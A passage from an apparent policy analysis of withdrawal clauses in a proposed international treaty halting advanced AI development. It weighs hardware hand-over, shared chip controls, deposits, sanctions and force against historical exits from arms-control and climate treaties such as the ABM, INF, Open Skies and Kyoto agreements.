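Article 127 allowed the case to continue after the Philippines left the court, but only a later government arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague, six years after the withdrawal. According to the Associated Press's *ICC trial for ex-Philippine President Duterte to start in November* (2026), that government is also searching for his former police chief, Ronald dela Rosa, and has promised to hand him over. Burundi left in October 2017 and had no such change of policy. The court ruled that Burundi's duty to cooperate continued, but Ochoa reports that killings, disappearances and torture have gone on there with almost no one punished.

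Six years is far too long to wait when a training run takes 145 days. The threat of prosecution might still deter individuals, because an official or executive who ordered a banned run could not be sure the next government would protect them. Scher and colleagues suggest parties could explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

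Drafters can also borrow the rule that a matter opened before departure stays open. Each notice of withdrawal could automatically open an inspection file that names the sites inspectors may keep visiting and the date the visits end. Fixing both in advance would leave less room for the kind of dispute Kaufman raised.

The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector, continues to protect existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves. After Italy left, a British oil company still won an arbitration award against it over a blocked offshore project, although a review committee later annulled the award. The twenty-year protection had some force because a company with money at stake could bring a claim before outside arbitrators without waiting for Italy's government to agree. A halt on AI development has no obvious equivalent claimant, since a banned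 training run would endanger the whole world rather than one investor.

Some treaties postpone withdrawal in wartime. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that gives notice while fighting a war remains bound until peace. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines also delays withdrawal until the conflict ends. Ukraine, at war with Russia, announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension. If a treaty halting AI development copied this rule, inspectors would keep their rights during a war between two parties. But each government would then most want better military AI and be least willing to admit the other's inspectors.

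### Whether a state leaving to resume would comply

A government that leaves to train larger systems has a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and note that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT. The hand-over duty might seem useless if only states with no interest in advanced AI obeyed it.

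But refusal would also give the other parties a warning. Without the duty, a state preparing to resume training could behave lawfully for the whole notice period. The duty would require it to open its data centres and let inspectors seal the chips, so a refusal would be a visible breach months before it could leave. This works only if the treaty sets early deadlines. If inspectors must have sealed every large cluster by day 60 and the state refuses, the others have 305 days before its withdrawal takes effect, more than the 240 days they needed in the earlier example to agree on a response and carry it out.

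This margin exists only if the state waits for its notice to expire before it starts training. If it began the 145-day run on day 60, it would finish on day 205, while a response that also began on day 60 would take until day 300. The remaining parties would then have to prepare part of their response before anyone gave notice.

If a departing state refuses to cooperate, the other parties also have a lawful ground to act. A state that has given notice is still a party, so under Article XI of the MIRI draft the Council could demand its hardware or call for sanctions, and Article XII allows force as a last resort. If the certificate is a condition of leaving, a state that refuses to cooperate has not validly left, and the others can keep treating it as a party in breach. But a departing state that sits on the Council could block a finding against itself, so the treaty should let the inspectors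 record a missed deadline as a breach without a vote.

A legal ground does not guarantee action, as the Security Council's inaction over North Korea in 2003 showed. A legal ground matters most to governments and companies undecided about joining sanctions. They would find it easier to cut off a state that had broken a clear promise than one that had lawfully left the treaty.

The duty to hand over hardware may also help show why a state is leaving. A government that objects to the cost of inspections but has no plans for advanced AI can hand over its few clusters and show that it is harmless. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the state might intend to race, or it might fear an outsider's progress and want to keep its chips for defence. Giving a state lighter duties once the technical panel had confirmed its ground for leaving would help to tell these cases apart, but the state would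 keep working hardware.

More seriously, a government that wants to resume AI development may prefer to stay in the treaty and train in secret, because leaving openly would mean losing its chips. The other states would then get no warning. The hand-over duty also makes states less willing to join. In the earlier worked example, the state joins only if it would lose less than 40 by leaving, because (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 40) = 0. If the hand-over raised that loss from 5 to 35, joining would be worth only 1, and at 45 the state would refuse to join.

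Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because they think a state that leaves gives up any right to AI infrastructure. Under their draft, a government can leave the treaty's institutions but cannot lawfully keep the means to do what the treaty forbade. The clause offers little to a state that wants to be able to withdraw and resume development if the treaty goes badly.

### Shared control of the chips

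Scher and colleagues mention three arrangements that could hold or disable a departing state's hardware without its cooperation. They left all three out of the draft, which they say is limited to minimal deterrence.

The United States and China would install **mutual shut-off switches** inside covered clusters that would let either government permanently shut down the other's clusters. Scher and colleagues write that such methods are available or need only "a little technological investment", but their discussion of chip security is less optimistic. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that they cite, estimated that ideal on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop and that weaker versions might be ready in months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report and still expected development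 to take two to five more years.

A treaty signed in 2026 therefore could not rely on secure switches. The estimate also assumes a state that might tamper with the controls but would face major consequences if caught. A state that had openly broken with the treaty would have less to fear from being caught, so the controls might have to meet a higher standard and take longer to develop.

Either government could abuse the switch by using it during a trade dispute or a military crisis when nobody had given notice of withdrawal. The damage would be permanent and would extend to hospitals and banks that ran permitted models on the same chips. Fear of retaliation would discourage this, but less so for the country with fewer chips to lose. A fault or a successful cyberattack could also trigger the switch when neither government meant to use it. Each power would be giving its main rival the means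 to disable part of its economy, and armed forces that depended on the same data centres would object strongly.

**Licences that several parties renew.** Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip so that it worked only while several parties kept approving its licence. If a state left, the others could withhold approval, and that state's chips would stop working. The parties could renew the licences if the dispute ended, whereas a switch that destroys a cluster can't be reversed.

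This option would take longer to prepare because the locks have to be installed on the chips. After the two to five years of development, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that producing new chips with such controls might take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that governments could retrofit old chips in one to two years if they were already tracking them. If these stages follow one another, retrofitted locks are three to seven years away, and new chips with locks are six to nine years away. Until then, a departing state would still have many chips that could run without a licence.

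The length of the licence determines how much computation a state could perform after the others stopped approving renewals. With 30-day licences, the example cluster could perform up to 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the large run, before it stopped. Weekly licences would cut that to 2.4 × 10^25. But with short licences, a brief quarrel or a failure in the renewal system could stop chips everywhere.

The number of approvals needed affects the risk of abuse. If every licensing party had to approve, any one of them could shut down another's chips by doing nothing. If any three of five were enough, no single government could shut down another's chips, and a departing state would need two others to keep its own running. The United States and China might still refuse this arrangement, because both would depend indefinitely on foreign permission to run their computers, and each would suspect that the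 other's engineers had hidden something in the locks.

Parties could place their key AI infrastructure in data centres in third countries, where the host could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. This needs no new chip technology, and cloud customers already routinely use distant computers. The main delay is construction. Based on the building times given earlier, a host with power and land available might need four months to a year to build each large site, and moving most of the world's AI chips would take much longer.

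The host would have considerable power over the owner. It could seize the chips on a pretext, demand payment or give in to pressure from the owner's rival. It could also use the chips to train a prohibited system itself. Spreading the chips among several hosts, with inspectors from both powers at each site, would reduce these risks. Each host would also have to give up the chips if it left the treaty.

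A great power would find it hard to keep computers in another country if its armed forces or intelligence services needed them, and its companies would resist moving assets worth billions of dollars. It might agree to move only some of its chips. By the figures in the table, a state that kept 10,000 of its 100,000 chips at home would need four years for the large run if it lost the rest, so even this partial arrangement would be worthwhile.

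If negotiators wanted on-chip locks but could not wait for them, the treaty could require their installation once inspectors had tested a secure design. Until then, it would rely on chip production limits and inspectors stationed at the declared sites. Both powers would have to install the locks at the same pace, because the first to finish would be exposed to the other's control until the other caught up.

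## Attaching penalties that a departing state would pay

A penalty for breaking a treaty has little force if a state can leave before it has to pay. Canada did this with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. Canada was going to miss its target for 2008 to 2012 by a wide margin. China Daily (2011) reported that the country had to give notice of withdrawal by the end of 2011 or be legally bound to pay a penalty.

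Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011. The official notification, the United Nations' *Canada* (2011), records that Canada gave notice on 15 December and that the withdrawal would take effect a year later. Canada therefore left sixteen days before the end of the period its target covered.

Kent said that leaving would save about $14 billion. He called this sum "penalties", according to *Canada out of Kyoto* (Maclean's), which also pointed readers to an analyst's attempts to work out what the penalties would really have been. *Canada formally abandons Kyoto Protocol* (Curry and McCarthy, 2011) described the same sum as the cost of buying carbon credits abroad to make up the shortfall. *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (Physics Today, 2011) cited a BBC figure of $13.6 billion for meeting the obligations. The saving was therefore a minister's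 estimate of the cost of complying, not a fine that anyone had imposed.

Kyoto's notice period was one year, the same as in the MIRI draft, but it didn't help because compliance was assessed only at the end of a five-year period. A halt treaty could avoid this problem by requiring checks every three months. Inspectors would then complete about four checks between a state's notice and its departure, and the state would still face penalties for any violations they found, even after it left.

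This would still not apply to a government that obeyed the treaty until its withdrawal took effect and resumed training the next day. Lawful withdrawal does not even harm a state's reputation for compliance, as Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans explain in *Insuring the weak*. Deterring such a government requires a penalty for withdrawal itself.

### The costs of leaving

| Exit cost | Who imposes it | Example under a halt | Main weakness |
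|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the treaty | The treaty's own bodies | Loss of a deposit paid on joining | Hard to collect from a state that has left |
| Sanctions | Other governments | Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans | Each government must decide to act |
| Loss of benefits | States that supplied them | No more AI chips from the remaining parties | Small for a state that makes its own |
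| Loss of trust | Each government separately | Fewer agreements in later years | Slow, and hard to predict |

A deposit solves the problem of collecting the penalty, because someone else already holds the money when the state leaves. It is harder to decide how large the deposit should be. At the prices used earlier, $14 billion would buy about 450,000 H100 chips, enough for four and a half of the 100,000-chip clusters in the examples. Few governments would give up that much lightly, but a great power that believed superintelligence was within reach might consider it a minor expense.

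A departing state would mainly lose access to hardware and markets. Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues add that the parties could also bar those states from renting chips remotely or using AI models over the internet. In a later article, MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-member states, and expects those states' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete.

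A penalty deters withdrawal only if it adds to the losses a state already bears. If the United States kept its existing restrictions on chip sales to China during a halt, China would lose little if it withdrew and the remaining parties cut off its supply. If the treaty relaxed those restrictions, China would have more to lose by leaving, but it would also have more chips. The United States is in a different position because, if it left, the remaining parties would depend on it for Nvidia's chip designs.

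### What departing states have lost in trust

The best statistical evidence comes from Schmidt (2023). *Damaged Relations* uses the United Nations Treaty Series to trace the history of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. The data include 74,255 ratifications and 572 cases in which one state left a treaty while others remained bound. Because one departure makes others more likely, Schmidt focuses on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

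For each case, Schmidt counted how many of the treaties the departing state had already joined were ratified by other states each year. He then compared the remaining members of the abandoned treaty with states that had never belonged to it. He matched the two groups on their record over the previous four years, including their trade and shared treaties with the departing state, their power and their level of democracy.

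A simplified example in his paper shows the calculation. Before the exit, members join an average of 1.5 treaties that include the departing state, and afterwards 0.5, a fall of 1. The average for non-members falls from 1 to 0.5. This fall of 0.5 represents the change that members would have seen without the exit, so the exit accounts for the other 0.5 of the members' fall. This method is called difference-in-differences.

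In the real data, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state over the seven years after its announcement. The average treaty had about 25 members, which together would otherwise have made 368 such ratifications in that time, and they made about 29 fewer. Non-members did not significantly change their behaviour, which suggests that governments react more to a broken relationship than to general news that a state is unreliable.

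The fall was larger when the departing state was a major power and when the treaty had many members. It also spread to agreements on other subjects after exits from economic and security treaties. All of this would apply if the United States or China left a widely joined halt, so the fall would probably exceed 7.9 per cent.

The design cannot prove that withdrawal caused the fall. It assumes that both groups would have followed parallel paths if nobody had left. They did so in the years before the exits, but members may still have differed from non-members in ways Schmidt could not measure, such as how much they cared about the treaty. His records leave out states that stopped complying without withdrawing, and they include exits from treaties of no political importance. He thinks both make the estimate too small. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so there is little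 direct evidence on arms control.

His main security case is France, which in 1966 left the agreement governing NATO forces on its soil. President Lyndon Johnson told his officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still sought tougher terms from France in the negotiations that followed. The United States also took advantage of France's isolation in Europe to push through a round of trade talks. The other members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but by 1972 the rate had returned to its earlier level.

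A government might well leave despite the loss of trust. On 7 January 2026 the United States withdrew from more than 60 international agreements and organizations, according to Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026). The administration called them "anti-American, useless, and wasteful", and the prospect of any loss of trust did not stop it from withdrawing.

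A powerful state may gain from leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals do not generally cause international organizations to end, although the departure of founding members can hasten it. When economically powerful states left, the organizations seemed more likely to survive, often because they reformed or the state came back. The departing state often wanted such reform. The United States and China would be both founders of a halt and economic powers, so their departure could either hasten the treaty's end or make it more likely to survive. The findings are also about what happened to the organizations and do not measure what the departing state lost.

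Voters who already support a leader are unlikely to punish that leader for withdrawing. In the United States, Democrats tend to oppose leaving international organizations and Republicans tend to favour it, and a president can use an announcement to rally supporters. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Arias concludes that such announcements mainly influence the leader's own side, while public support for cooperation in other countries stays largely intact. That support would help the remaining parties keep a halt going, but it would put little domestic pressure on the government that left.

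### What sanctions did to North Korea

After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718, a far heavier penalty than lost goodwill. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, though some governments deny that North Korea ever validly left. MIRI calls them "crippling" and considers North Korea a good historical example of how to treat a country that acquires dangerous technology.

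North Korea's case is a fair example of punishment. The sanctions imposed real hardship and showed that the Security Council can still act against a state that has announced its withdrawal. They may also have discouraged others from leaving, since no other party to the NPT has given notice. But most parties never wanted nuclear weapons, so it is hard to know how many the sanctions deterred.

The sanctions on North Korea did not stop its weapons programme, and they came more than three years after it announced its withdrawal. On the same timetable, a state that left a halt would finish the 145-day training run in the earlier example long before it faced sanctions.

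Sanctions can work better as something to bargain with. The Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. That deal took years to reach, and Iran was still a party to the NPT with inspectors in the country. If a state's inspection duties ended when it left a halt treaty, the other parties could not easily check whether it had stopped training AI models in return for sanctions relief.

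### How Article XII of the MIRI draft works

Besides sanctions, the MIRI draft authorizes what Article XII calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging an AI project by cyberattack, seizing chips and using military force to destroy hardware. A party may take them if there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is trying, or imminently intends, to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the treaty's main restrictions.

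Protective Actions can target a state that isn't a party to the treaty. Under Article XV, a country that has withdrawn remains subject to Article XII. Departing states also acknowledge under Article XV that cooperating in handing over their hardware helps everyone avoid Protective Actions. In effect, a state can expect to avoid them if it gives up its chips before leaving, but not if it keeps the chips and starts training.

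The parties must try other measures before Protective Actions, except in emergencies. Article XII lists trade restrictions and economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It does not specify how long each measure must last, or how badly it must fail, before the parties can use force. A government facing a 145-day training run could reasonably claim that it was an emergency and use force without trying the other measures.

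The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state taking it must minimize harm to civilians where practical. The state may not use the action to change a government or take territory. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement naming the activities and assets it is targeting and its conditions for stopping. It must end the action if the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, or if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware.

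The Executive Council reviews each action and can respond to an improper one as it would to any other violation. But the article doesn't require the Council's approval beforehand, so each party can act on its own judgment of the evidence.

The review is also weak in the cases that matter most. The United States or China could block a finding against its own attack, and if one of them had left a two-member Council, the other would be reviewing itself. *Article XII* of the earlier If Anyone Builds It draft required the Council to report its review to a conference of all the parties, but the later draft dropped that step. Restoring it would give other governments a formal opportunity to object, though it would not stop an unjustified attack.

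### Whether the treaty should threaten force openly

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken. They spell theirs out because they consider deterrence central to the treaty, and a threat deters better if everyone knows what would trigger it. Writing the threat down also lets them limit it. They want force available because the danger of the technology would not deter a government that wrongly sees superintelligence as beneficial. MIRI adds that states which understood the danger might attack anyway, and presents the treaty's inspections, dispute procedure and orderly exit as ways to make an attack unnecessary.

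The legal objection starts with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51, however, preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require action in advance. But training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so justifying a strike on a data centre would require a very broad reading of self-defence.

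The parties cannot settle this among themselves, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and a country that never joined the halt has not agreed to any exception. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the Charter, which provides for military action to keep the peace, but it gives that power to the Security Council, not to individual states. Their other precedents include the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states do attack weapons programmes, but they do not show that such attacks are lawful.

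Iran and Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could, and both would probably regard an attack on their largest data centres as an act of war. Under Article XII, the parties are not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation, but this would no longer bind a country that had left. The threat of a strike adds little to deterrence if a great power does not believe it, and if a departing government does believe it, that government has a reason to hide its chips, hurry its training run and put its forces on alert before anyone strikes.

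A government could also use a penalty of force as a pretext for an attack. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over stockpiles of banned weapons that inspectors never found. Evidence about AI would be easier to exaggerate. Under the MIRI draft's low limit, even a small project could break the ban on training, and a government looking for an excuse could claim that the project was aimed at superintelligence. The public statement and the ban on seizing territory would help other states recognize an abuse, but only after the attack.

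On balance, the treaty gains more from openness about economic measures than about military ones, because governments can prepare and publish sanctions in advance without raising serious doubts about their legality under the Charter. The limits in Article XII are still worth keeping. The parties could promise to respect those limits if they used force, without claiming that the treaty made the force lawful.

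### How large a penalty has to be

A simple sum shows how much a threatened penalty must cost. Suppose that leaving is worth 100 to a government and that the other parties would impose a penalty with a probability of 0.4. The government stays if the expected penalty is greater than the gain:

0.4 × penalty > 100, so penalty > 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250.

The penalty must therefore be two and a half times as large as the benefit of leaving. It can be smaller if the state is sure to lose something by leaving. If the benefit is 100 and the state is sure to lose 60, perhaps in surrendered hardware, the threatened penalty only has to outweigh the remaining 40.

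| Probability that the others act | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if the state also loses 60 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 111 | More than 44 |
| 0.4 | More than 250 | More than 100 |
| 0.1 | More than 1,000 | More than 400 |

A delayed penalty has to be larger. If a government counts a loss next year as only 80 per cent as bad as the same loss today, a penalty that arrives after three years counts for about half as much (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), so the required penalty rises from 250 to about 488. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might value leaving at 1,000 instead of 100, which would multiply every figure in the table's middle column by ten.

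The chance that other states impose penalties is probably low when the departing state is a great power. China and the United States can each veto sanctions in the Security Council and, until they leave, in the MIRI draft's Executive Council. Many countries depend on trade with both, so sanctioning either would hurt their own economies. Allies might side with the departing state or ask for exemptions. Each government would also prefer that others bear the burden of punishment, a problem Schmidt calls the "sanctioners' dilemma". Military force is even less likely against a state with nuclear weapons.

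The penalty must also be larger if it depends on more governments. Suppose sanctions work only if five major economies all take part, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all five join is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed 305. If any three of the five were enough, the chance would rise to about 94 per cent and the required penalty would fall to about 106. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since one refusal would encourage others, but the comparison is still a reason to prefer measures that a few countries can make effective. Cutting off supplies of chip-making equipment is one such measure, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

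Drafters can also make punishment the default. Parties could pass sanctions laws when they join, to take effect automatically if inspectors report that a departing state has kept its chips. A government that wanted to spare the state would then have to act publicly to stop the sanctions. Deposits and the jointly renewed chip licences described earlier work the same way, because the penalty follows if nobody acts. A legislature could still repeal its law under pressure, so punishment would be more likely but not certain.

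### Making exit costly without trapping everyone

Huysmans and Crombez (2019), in *Making exit costly but efficient*, explain why it would be a mistake to set penalties as high as possible, even if high penalties deter departure. They model a federation of two members, either of which may later find that it no longer benefits from belonging. A departing member pays the other a penalty, and both bear one-off costs of separating, such as legal and administrative work.

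Their central result is that the penalty should make the departing member take account of what the other loses. From the payoffs in their model, the right amount is

penalty = the other member's benefit from staying together + the other member's one-off cost.

Suppose the other member gains 60 from the union and separation would cost each side 10. The penalty should be 70, which brings the total cost of leaving to 80. If staying costs the unhappy member 100, it leaves, and the two are better off together because separation costs them 20 in total, while staying would have cost them 40 (100 − 60). If staying costs it only 50, it stays, as it should, because the union still produces a joint gain of 10.

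The penalty can be negative. If the other member was also losing 30 from the union, the formula gives −30 + 10 = −20, so the member that leaves receives 20. Under a halt, both sides might be losing from the treaty if researchers had found a safe way to build the banned systems but the Council could not agree on new rules. A fixed penalty of 250 would then keep both sides in a treaty that no longer helped either of them.

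The penalty also has an upper limit, because a member of the federation can leave by force and a state can leave a halt by breaking it. If a government would lose 80 by leaving lawfully and 75 by leaving unlawfully, it will leave unlawfully. Huysmans and Crombez argue that even a fixed penalty can be useful if it is low enough to prevent this. The punishment for starting to train before the notice period ends should therefore be clearly heavier than the penalty for leaving the halt lawfully.

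Real cases give the model some support. Montenegro left its union with Serbia peacefully in 2006, after a three-year wait and a referendum that passed the required 55 per cent. Nevis stayed with Saint Kitts in 1998 because only 62 per cent voted to leave, short of the required two-thirds. These cases do not test the model closely, and they concern voting hurdles and delays more than payments. The model also assumes that each member knows the other's gains and losses, which rival governments would have strong reasons to misstate.

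A reader commenting on Huysmans and Crombez's *Lessons from Article 50* (2019) drew on the work of the economist Ronald Coase to object that no penalty is needed if the remaining members lose more from a departure than the departing member gains, because they can offer it enough to stay. *Lessons from Article 50* responds that such bargains are often politically too difficult to strike after the dispute has begun. Under a treaty to halt AI development, they would also reward threats, since any government could announce its departure and wait for an offer.

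The model fits a halt least well when the stakes are highest, because no payment could compensate other countries for a catastrophe. The formula therefore gives no workable price for a state that leaves with its data centres running. If the state has handed over its chips, the others lose much less, mainly the cost of monitoring it more closely. The penalty could therefore depend on how much computing power inspectors have not accounted for when the notice period ends. A small country with no large clusters would then pay almost nothing. That would make the treaty easier to join for governments with no seat on the Council, which Daßler and colleagues would expect to insist on being able to leave cheaply.

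## Preparing for what the other parties do after one leaves

Penalties affect the state that leaves, but a halt survives only if enough of the other parties stay. The fullest record of how a rival reacts when a great power leaves a treaty comes from the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which President Bush announced in December 2001. Experts still disagree about what harm the withdrawal did, partly because the disputed consequences took years to appear.

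### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

The treaty on the *Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could build two local defences with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. According to its preamble, limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. A country has less need to build more missiles if it is sure that the ones it has will get through.

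Amending the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the agreement of both the United States and Russia. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration asked Russia to accept changes that would allow a national missile defence, and Russia refused. It warned that without the treaty's limits the whole framework of agreements on offensive weapons could collapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*. The United States could then either accept the limits or leave, much like a state that has lost a vote to relax a halt on AI development.

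The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the American notice of 13 December 2001. Bush focused on future attacks in his speech that day, but the formal notice was closer to the wording of the withdrawal clause because it listed things that had already happened. In the notice, the United States stated that since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to, and that some had shown they would use them against the United States. It added that several states were developing long-range missiles. It did not accuse Russia of anything and described relations with it as cooperative. Withdrawal would take effect after the required six months.

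Russia replied mildly the same day. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but no surprise. He said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. He also proposed a legally binding cut to between 1,500 and 2,200 nuclear warheads on each side.

The two presidents signed a treaty on these cuts in Moscow on 24 May 2002, twenty days before the American withdrawal took effect. It was much looser than the treaty it followed. Each side had to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty would expire. Each could choose which weapons to cut and how. The United States counted only warheads deployed on missiles or held at bomber bases, so it could put others in storage. The treaty had no inspections and relied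 on those under the 1991 START treaty, which was due to end three years before the deadline. Either party could leave on three months' notice without citing an extraordinary event.

Russia also took a sharper step on 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, when its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by START II. That treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. It had never entered into force, so Russia gave up only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it took effect. Russia had approved START II in 2000 on the condition that the ABM Treaty survived. Washington blamed Russia's conditions for the outcome, and Moscow blamed the United States for never ratifying a related set of agreements from 1997.

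### Two readings of what the withdrawal cost

Dodge (2020), in *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, argues that the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did little harm. Critics had predicted an arms race and the end of arms control with Russia, yet within six months the two countries agreed to deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals. By 2020 the United States had deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than Russia had around Moscow. Dodge also doubts that the treaty had restrained anyone. While it was in force, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 nuclear weapons in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s. In her view, Russia's leaders revived their complaints about missile defence later, when it suited them politically.

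The 2002 treaty is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. Both presidents had announced their cuts before they negotiated the text, and Bush told the Senate that the United States would have been prepared to make its cuts alone. Since both sides already intended to make the cuts, their agreement does not show that they could still restrain each other. The earlier limit on defences did fail to stop the Soviet Union from building up its offensive arsenal, though nobody knows how many weapons it would have built without the limit.

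The Carnegie Endowment's *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2021) calls the withdrawal an "epic mistake". The treaty would have let the United States place up to 100 interceptors in North Dakota. According to the commentary, these would have been about as effective against North Korea as the 44 it built in Alaska and California, a type that had hit its target in 11 of 19 tests. Meanwhile, Russia developed new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, and China put several warheads on some of its missiles and tested a weapon that releases a glider from orbit.

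In a speech in March 2018, Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a hypersonic glider as Russia's response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. He said Russia had made proposals for years and the United States had rejected them all. Liang and Karamitsu report that Russia tested the missile and the drone, now named Burevestnik and Poseidon, in October 2025. Putin still uses the argument. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* quotes his warning, a few weeks before the tests, about American plans for interceptors in space, which the treaty would have banned.

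Putin's account deserves some suspicion because he is explaining his own government's weapons, and the dates fit it imperfectly. The Carnegie commentary takes the glider's first test, in about 2004, as support for his account, but a weapon ready to fly two years after the withdrawal took effect had probably been in development before it. The nuclear-powered weapons came much later. *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse* (Starchak, 2026) traces them to two fears that combined over time, one of missile defence and the other of the American lead in accurate conventional missiles, which no treaty limited. Russian planners worried that the United States could destroy most of their nuclear forces with conventional weapons and then intercept the rest. Russia could not afford to match the American conventional missiles, and a few very powerful weapons were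 cheaper than a full conventional build-up.

The loss of trust is harder to measure, but it affected later negotiations. A commentary from the Carnegie Moscow Center describes the withdrawal as a severe blow to the Russians and the start of the unravelling of nuclear arms control. The two countries still signed New START in 2010, so cooperation had not ended. But Starchak recounts that before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's foreign minister would discuss limits on the new weapons only together with the reasons for building them, including American missile defence, which the treaty had limited until the United States withdrew in 2002.

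The evidence best suggests that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was one cause of Russia's later weapons programmes, though probably not the only one. Russia's calm early reaction was a poor guide to what followed. Russia was weak in 2001, and Putin recalled in 2018 that its military equipment had been growing obsolete and its economy had depended on foreign loans. The remaining parties to a halt may likewise react mildly at first because they lack the chips to do anything else.

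### What followed three other exits

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (excerpts in the Los Angeles Times, *The Washington Summit*, 1987). The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, and on 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia, which denied the charge, announced its own suspension the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but abandoned that promise in August 2025.

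The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States gave notice in May 2020, despite a law that required the administration to tell Congress 120 days beforehand, and left on 22 November. Russia then asked the remaining parties to promise not to pass photographs of Russian territory to the United States, but did not get the guarantees it wanted. The Biden administration told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not rejoin. Russia gave notice in June and left on 18 December 2021, while the other 32 parties stayed.

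Five states left the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 in quick succession. The convention requires six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February. About 160 parties remained.

| Treaty | First notice | Next step by another state | Main reason for that step |
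|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | United States, December 2001 | Russia abandoned START II in June 2002 | The first exit itself |
| INF Treaty | United States, February 2019 | Russia suspended the treaty the same day | The American suspension, after a dispute over cheating |
| Open Skies | United States, May 2020 | Russia gave notice in June 2021 | The first exit itself |
| Landmine ban | Three Baltic states, June 2025 | Finland and Poland gave notice within eight weeks | A threat from Russia that all five shared |

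The withdrawals from the landmine convention are the weakest example of a chain reaction, even though they look the most like one. In March 2025, months before any state gave notice, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Latvia's freedom to lay mines did not endanger Poland, which would have faced the same threat from Russia if Latvia had stayed.

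The five governments still influenced one another somewhat. A small state that leaves a humanitarian treaty alone attracts more criticism than one that leaves with its neighbours, so acting together made leaving politically easier for each. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, so the shared threat did not lead every government to withdraw.

Open Skies was different because the American departure directly worsened Russia's position. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, while American allies could still fly over Russia and might share what they saw with the United States. If the United States had stayed, Russia would have had much less reason to leave.

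It is hard to tell from withdrawal statistics whether states are copying an earlier exit or responding to the same circumstances. Of the 572 exits in Schmidt's records, 350, or about 61 per cent, came after another state had already left the same treaty. Some of the later states reacted to the first departure, while others left because they faced the same problem or moved to a newer treaty.

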